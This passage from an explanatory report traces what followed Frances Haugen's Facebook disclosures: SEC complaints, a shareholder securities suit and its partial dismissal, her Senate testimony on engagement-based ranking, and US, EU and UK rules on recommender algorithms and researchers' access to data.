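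Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, traces the approach to SEC filings, beginning in 2017, about illegal content on Facebook. Some securities lawyers had doubts. In *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*, Howard Fischer, a partner at the law firm Moses & Singer, asked whether allegations of great social concern amounted to fraud.

The other seven complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors about harm to teenagers, its part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, ethnic violence abroad, its lenient treatment of prominent users, human trafficking, the size of its audience and how much hate speech it removed.

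The SEC is not known to have taken any public action on these complaints. When 60 Minutes asked in 2021, the SEC replied that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists, so it may never have opened one, or it may have closed one quietly. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and Covid-19, according to The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*. In January 2025 Amnesty International (2025) joined a whistleblower in urging the SEC to "open a formal investigation" into what Meta had told investors, in a submission about the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. They evidently knew of no investigation under way on that subject.

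### The investors go to court

Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, and Just Security had predicted that Haugen's complaints would give their lawyers a "road map." On 12 November 2021 the Ohio Public Employees Retirement System, a pension fund with about $125 billion in assets, sued Meta, Zuckerberg, Clegg and the chief financial officer, David Wehner, in federal court in California. According to the fund's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021), the share price fell by $54.08, or more than 14%, between 13 September and 21 October. That period includes the whole Journal series, Haugen's interview and a report on duplicate accounts, so the figure does not isolate investors' reaction to the ranking story.

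The fund had to prove more than a whistleblower does when reporting a violation. It had to show that Facebook had made a misleading statement about something material, knowingly or with deliberate recklessness, and that investors relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, before plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, their complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading and give facts that strongly suggest intent. The investors had to meet that standard largely with newspaper reports.

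PFA Pension, a Danish pension company, became joint lead plaintiff. The two funds' 200-page *Lead Plaintiffs' Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) argued that Meta changed the algorithm in 2018 to reverse a decline in engagement, soon learned that the change was spreading toxic content, and chose not to fix it. To show that this mattered to investors, the funds quoted Meta's statement that the size of its user base and users' level of engagement were "critical to our success." The lawsuit covered people who bought shares between 27 April and 21 October 2021, so the investors were challenging statements that executives made about the algorithm more than three years after changing it.

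### Why the claims about the algorithm failed

The investors challenged 60 statements, 23 of them about the algorithm and content moderation. On 30 September 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims based on all 23 in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The judge had to decide whether the investors had pleaded their case in enough detail. At that stage a court accepts their factual allegations as true and weighs no evidence, so the ruling did not find that Meta's statements were accurate.

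One of the 23 was Zuckerberg's description of the MSI change. He had said that Facebook made a "big shift" in 2018 even though it expected people to use the site less, and that the company considered the change a success because it improved users' experience. The judge treated this as an opinion. Under the precedents the judge applied, an opinion can support a fraud claim only if it is objectively wrong and the speaker does not believe it. The investors had alleged neither, so the ruling left open whether the change had been a success.

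The investors got further with a blunter statement, in which one defendant said it was "simply false" that Facebook amplifies ideas users disagree with. Meta called this an opinion too, but the judge disagreed because the statement could be checked. The investors still had to give specific reasons to believe it was false, and they relied on the Journal's quotations from internal reports, including the "Collateral damage" memo.

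The judge found that those quotations lacked enough detail. The investors had not said who wrote the reports, who received them or what research they were based on. The reports also dated from 2017 to 2019, whereas the statements dated from 2021, and a statement has to be false when someone makes it. The gap mattered because by 2021 Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and weakened downstream MSI for civic and health posts, so a report on the 2018 formula did not necessarily describe the 2021 feed.

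Even if the reports counted, the judge said, they did not contradict most of what Meta had said. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2021 that "we go out of our way to try to reduce" extremist content. That statement and the reports can both be true, because an algorithm can spread such content as a side effect while staff work to remove it. This reasoning does not resolve the investors' challenge to Meta's denial that Facebook amplifies ideas users disagree with, and the judge did not apply it there. That challenge failed only because of the sourcing and the dates.

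The ruling does not discuss Anna Stepanov's April 2020 memo, in which she reported Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend the downstream change. The memo's named author, date and known audience would have answered part of the objection. But it was written a year before the earliest statement at issue, and the decision it recorded about a fix did not contradict anything Zuckerberg later told investors.

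The judge dismissed the claim based on Clegg's September 2021 post, which denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, along with claims based on a group of statements about content moderation. Timing was less of a problem for these claims, because the investors had a document from March 2021 estimating that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech. The judge again objected that they had not identified the document's author or scope, and added that a low removal rate did not contradict statements that Meta was working to remove hate speech or that there was less of it. This reasoning barely applies to Clegg's statement about research, and the ruling gives no separate reason for dismissing the claim based on his post.

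None of this binds the SEC, which has Haugen's documents and can demand others. The claims about the algorithm failed under strict pleading rules that apply to private lawsuits.

### What survived

Fourteen of the 60 statements survived. In two of them, Meta had suggested that "cross-check", the system that shielded prominent users from normal enforcement, applied only in limited circumstances. The claims based on those two went ahead against Meta, Zuckerberg and Clegg. The judge dismissed most of the other cross-check claims because, like those about the algorithm, they lacked detail. For the two that went ahead, the investors could also cite an October 2021 report in which Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised its account of the system as misleading.

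The other 12 concerned young users, mainly on Instagram, and the claims went ahead against Meta, Zuckerberg, Instagram's policy head Karina Newton and the global head of safety, Antigone Davis. The judge was less strict about old evidence here, accepting a 2019 internal study to support the claim that statements made in 2021 had left out known harm to teenagers. This was partly because Meta had cited no legal authority for why such allegations were insufficient.

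To show intent, the investors argued that executives had lied to keep engagement and profits high. The judge rejected this argument because almost any company wants to make money, and looked instead at each person's connection to the subject. Zuckerberg had taken part in cross-check decisions and had said Clegg was involved, and Clegg had acknowledged overseeing policy in the area. Zuckerberg, Newton and Davis had all publicly discussed the research on young users, which suggested that they knew what it contained. The judge dropped the fraud claims against seven other executives, including Wehner and Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram.

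The judge gave the investors until 30 October 2024 to amend most of the dismissed claims, including those based on Zuckerberg's MSI statement and Clegg's post. The case history in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G, mentions no new complaint. It says the court denied Meta's motion "in substantial part", although the judge had dismissed the claims based on 46 of the 60 statements. In January 2026, the page listed the case as in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents.

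The funds have also asked the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares in the period. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* reports that they argue, among other things, that Meta misled investors about the safety of its platforms for young users. It is unclear whether the court had ruled on the request by late 2026.

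## The Senate testimony and the laws on algorithmic ranking

Frances Haugen testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021, two days after she identified herself on 60 Minutes. The hearing was about protecting children online, and most of the questions concerned Instagram and teenagers. A few senators asked about the 2018 ranking change and what Congress should do about feeds that work the same way. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and London were already drafting rules for such feeds, so several of the measures below predate her disclosures.

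### Haugen's case against engagement-based ranking

Haugen criticized "engagement-based ranking", which orders posts by how likely people are to respond to them. According to the transcript in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, she told Senator John Thune that a post is more likely to get a click, comment or reshare if it provokes an extreme reaction. She said Facebook wanted users to give their friends "little hits of dopamine" so that the friends would post more, rather than for the users' own benefit. She added that Facebook had run experiments confirming that the friends did post more. Her account fits the experiments with extra likes and comments in the internal note of December 2017.

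She told Senator Jerry Moran that MSI counted a comment as meaningful even if it contained bullying or hate speech. Some of her claims about the ranking's effects went further than the memos. She said Facebook "did nothing" about BuzzFeed's complaint, but Facebook's researchers had investigated the complaint, and the company later cut the weight of reactions. She also said the ranking was forcing politicians to take positions they knew their own constituents disliked. The parties had made a weaker claim to Facebook's researchers, that they had changed some positions to suit the platform.

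Her most serious charge was that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in places like Ethiopia. She said Facebook relied on artificial intelligence to catch the dangerous posts that its ranking promoted, but that those systems would find at most 10 to 20% of hate speech. They also worked in only two of the six languages she counted in Ethiopia. This could plausibly make the same formula more damaging in one country than in another. She gave the senators no estimate of how much violence the ranking had caused.

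The same weakness affected Facebook's 2020 fix, which weakened downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Haugen told Senator Maria Cantwell that the software recognised so few of these posts that 80 to 90% of them still got the old ranking. She also said that Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had "any impact" on the overall measure. Stepanov's memo, as Hagey and Horwitz quote it, has a looser condition, a "material tradeoff". They also report that Facebook was already making changes in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

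Haugen said Facebook had never "set out to make a destructive platform". Her criticism was that staff pursued a number and nobody stepped in when this caused harm, so Zuckerberg's defence of the company's motives that evening did not answer her. She held him responsible because he controlled over 55% of the voting shares. She suggested that Facebook protected MSI because employees' bonuses depended on it, but told Cantwell that this was only her and Horwitz's interpretation.

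She also applied the term "engagement-based ranking" to Instagram, where she said such ranking could lead a teenager from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia. Instagram's system shows each person more of what they linger over. The MSI formula promoted posts that people were likely to discuss with one another, so reducing the weight of comments would do little to help the teenager.

### Her remedies

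*Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her written testimony, argues that regulation should start with "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook." Without it, she argued, regulating the company was like regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. She wrote that changes to Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, "will not be sufficient." The statement does not mention engagement-based ranking or chronological feeds.

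Under questioning, Haugen was much more supportive of changing Section 230. When Moran asked what Facebook would fear most, she recommended removing the law's protection from decisions about algorithms. She said a platform has complete control over how it ranks posts, even though it has limited control over what people post. In a second transcript, CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), she predicts that Facebook would abandon engagement-based ranking if the law made it "responsible for the consequences of their intentional ranking decisions."

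These positions are compatible. In her spoken opening, she called changes to Section 230 important but said they would not be enough on their own. Liability also depends on access to data, because someone who sues over a ranking decision has to show what the system did. The investors' claims about Meta's algorithm later failed largely because the investors had little evidence beyond newspaper quotations.

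Haugen's views on chronological feeds are harder to turn into a law. She told Senator Ted Cruz that she was a "strong proponent" of ordering posts by time, with "a little bit of spam demotion." But when Senator Rick Scott asked about requiring users' consent to algorithms, she worried that people offered both feeds would choose the more addictive one. Thune had asked her about his bill to give users such a choice, and she replied that it was not just a question of options. She wanted platforms to be safer for everyone, for instance by making users open a link before resharing it.

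She also proposed a federal regulator where people with experience inside these companies could work for a time. She opposed breaking up Facebook, arguing that each part would still rank content by engagement and the poorer part would have less money for safety.

### Clegg's defence of ranked feeds

On ABC on 10 October, Nick Clegg responded to the proposal for chronological feeds. He said that removing the algorithm across the board would mean that "people would see more, not less hate speech, more not less misinformation." He compared the ranking systems to a giant spam filter that finds bad content and moves it down. He pointed out that Facebook users could already switch to a chronological feed. Carter (2021) published the exchange in *Facebook has been working hard to spin recent press around the company*, for the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, and objected that Facebook's systems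 also promoted plenty of harmful content.

Clegg was describing the part of the system that demotes harmful posts, while Haugen was describing the part that rewards predicted responses. A company could stop ranking posts by predicted comments and still demote harmful ones, and Haugen had asked for at least a spam filter. Clegg's warning is a strong argument against a purely chronological feed, and the 2020 election experiment gives it some support, since people with such a feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but it does not justify giving comments so much weight.

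The filter also works only where Facebook has built one. In another interview that day, Clegg said that five in every 10,000 pieces of content people saw on Facebook were hate speech. That is an average for the whole platform, so it could be accurate even if users in an unsupported language saw far more. Like Haugen, Clegg supported creating a digital regulator. He said that only lawmakers could create one and that Facebook would welcome it.

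### Liability for recommendations

House Democrats responded first. On 14 October 2021, nine days after the hearing, Frank Pallone and three colleagues announced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which would have removed Section 230's main protection from some personalised recommendations. A platform would have lost that protection only if it knew or should have known that it was making a personalised recommendation, or made one recklessly, and if the recommendation "materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person."

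Axios' *Congress vs. "the algorithm"* (2021) described the first condition as covering platforms that act "knowingly or recklessly", but "should have known" is a lower standard. The condition also concerns knowledge of the recommendation, so a platform could meet it without knowing that the post was dangerous. Facebook could hardly deny knowing that it personalises its feed, so most cases would have depended on the injury.

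Even then, removing immunity would only have let a case proceed, and the injured person would still have needed some other law under which to sue. The bill would also have done little about the problem described in the memos, because a ranking formula that fills someone's feed with political quarrels may leave them angrier and worse informed without causing a severe emotional injury.

The bill exempted services with five million or fewer monthly users, the results of a user's own searches, and infrastructure such as web hosting. It had no express exemption for chronological feeds.

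The bill's link to the disclosures is unusually clear. Robertson (2021) reported for The Verge that it followed Haugen's recommendation. Next TV's *New Section 230 Bill Would Target 'Malicious' Algorithms* quoted Mike Doyle, a co-sponsor, as saying "We finally have proof" that some platforms put profit before the public good. Scholars, groups backed by tech companies, and the digital rights group Fight for the Future opposed the bill. Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, told Axios that it was well-intentioned but "a total mess."

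On 1 December 2021 a House subcommittee held a hearing on proposals to change Section 230 and put Hagey and Horwitz's article in the record. The subcommittee had asked the law professor Eugene Volokh (2021) to analyse five of the bills. He testified that Pallone's bill would "sharply limit" immunity for personalised recommendations such as YouTube's. The bill went no further than the subcommittee, as LegiScan's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* records.

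Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act on 18 November 2025. It would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death when designing, testing and running their recommendation algorithms. A platform that failed to do so would lose its immunity, and victims or their representatives could sue in federal court for compensatory and punitive damages. Unlike Pallone's bill, this one creates a right to sue, but it leaves out emotional harm, which his covered. The bill exempts chronological sorting, which would give platforms a legal reason to offer it.

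Senator Kelly's office (2025) justified the bill in a one-page summary by comparing an algorithm to any other product whose design foreseeably causes harm. The summary does not mention Haugen or Facebook's memos. Throughout, the bill makes the same distinction Haugen did between users' posts and the company's ranking, but lawyers could have reached that idea in other ways, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Representatives Mike Kennedy and April McClain Delaney introduced a House version three days later. Congress.wiki's *Algorithm Accountability Act* lists no progress on the Senate bill after its introduction.

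### A feed without profiling

Thune's bill takes the approach Haugen doubted. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act (2021) would require large platforms to tell users when an algorithm selects posts using personal data that users did not supply for that purpose. Platforms would also have to offer a version without such an algorithm, with a prominent icon for switching between the two. That version could use what a user had deliberately provided, such as searches, saved preferences and the accounts they follow, but not their browsing history or inferences about them. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rule.

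The bill restricts the data used in a ranking but not the formula. Facebook could rank posts from the pages a user follows by the number of comments from all users, at 30 points each. That feed would use no forbidden data about the user but would still favor posts that provoke arguments.

Thune first introduced the bill in 2019 and reintroduced it on 10 June 2021, three months before the Journal's article, so the disclosures did not inspire it, though they did give it publicity. A House version with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors followed on 9 November 2021, according to Axios' *New bipartisan bill takes aim at algorithms* (2021). Tech Policy Press connected the House version with Haugen's exchange with Thune. It would have required the same alternative feed as the Senate bill.

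The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 as part of a children's safety package, according to *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024) from Senator Thune's office, but the package did not become law. The sponsors put the bill into the Kids Online Safety Act of 2025, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved unanimously on 5 August 2026, according to Thune's office (2026).

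The House had passed its own package in June by 267 votes to 117. It omitted the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Birnbaum (2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*) described the dispute as one over liability for harm to minors, at a time of growing legal scrutiny of platforms' effects on them. A separate House bill from November 2025 would make a feed without inferred personal data the default, but only for minors (Congress.wiki, *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act*). The debate in Congress was by then mostly about teenagers, while the memos the Journal had reported on five years earlier concerned political parties and publishers.

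The European Union already has a rule like Thune's that covers adults. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The European Commission proposed this option in December 2020, so it too predates Haugen's testimony. The rule began to apply to Facebook in August 2023. Like Thune's bill, it does not require chronological order or forbid ranking posts higher for drawing comments.

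In a Dutch case, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta hid the alternative feed and returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, weeks before a national election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to preserve users' choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge held that a setting that does not last defeats the act's aim of giving users real control. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission, not national courts, should decide such questions.

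The ruling weakens Clegg's point that users could already override the algorithm, at least for the Dutch apps as they worked in 2025. It cannot resolve Haugen's worry, because people may still prefer the profiled feed even when the alternative is just as easy to reach.

### Risk assessments and access to data

The remedy Haugen put first in writing, access to platforms' data, has made more progress in Europe than in the United States. At the Senate hearing, Amy Klobuchar asked her about Facebook's decision to block New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. Two months later, Klobuchar and Senators Chris Coons and Rob Portman announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill would require platforms to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, with safeguards for users' privacy. This is close to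 what Haugen had asked for, although academics had been seeking such access for years. The sponsors formally introduced the bill in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but neither version reached a full Senate vote.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year how their services, including recommender systems, contribute to "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content and harm to civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing their recommender systems. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works, and gives approved researchers access to data to study these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

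If these rules had existed in 2018, Facebook would have had to assess how its new ranking weights affected political debate, and would have been legally required to respond to an unfavourable finding. The act does not say how much engagement a company must give up, so the argument over Stepanov's "material tradeoff" could still have taken place, but with a regulator involved.

The Commission's 2020 proposal already included all these duties in some form. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament on 8 November 2021, while members were still amending the proposal. The final act went further by giving researchers at non-profit organisations, as well as universities, a route to publicly accessible data. That change came after her disclosures, but the timing alone does not show that she caused it.

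The British government had also published a draft law, the Online Safety Bill, in May 2021, before the Journal's series. Haugen gave evidence on 25 October to the parliamentary committee examining it, which quoted her in its report that December. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires companies to consider their algorithms when they assess the risk of users encountering illegal content, and it gives them further duties to protect children. But in November 2022 the government had dropped the duties concerning legal material harmful to adults, which might have covered some of what the memos described. The act's safety duties therefore largely exclude a political party's harsh but lawful attacks on its opponents when they are shown to adults. The act also gave researchers no right to data, although a 2025 law allows ministers to create one.

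The Commission began enforcing the European rules against Meta in 2024. In one of the cases it opened that April, it suspected that Meta was breaking the act by demoting political content in the feeds of Facebook and Instagram, the opposite of the concern raised in the 2018 complaints. The policy grew out of tests Facebook had announced in August 2021. In a second case, opened in May, the Commission is investigating whether the two services' algorithms encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into ever narrower content.

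In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers. By the end of 2025 it had not made a final decision on Meta's recommender systems.
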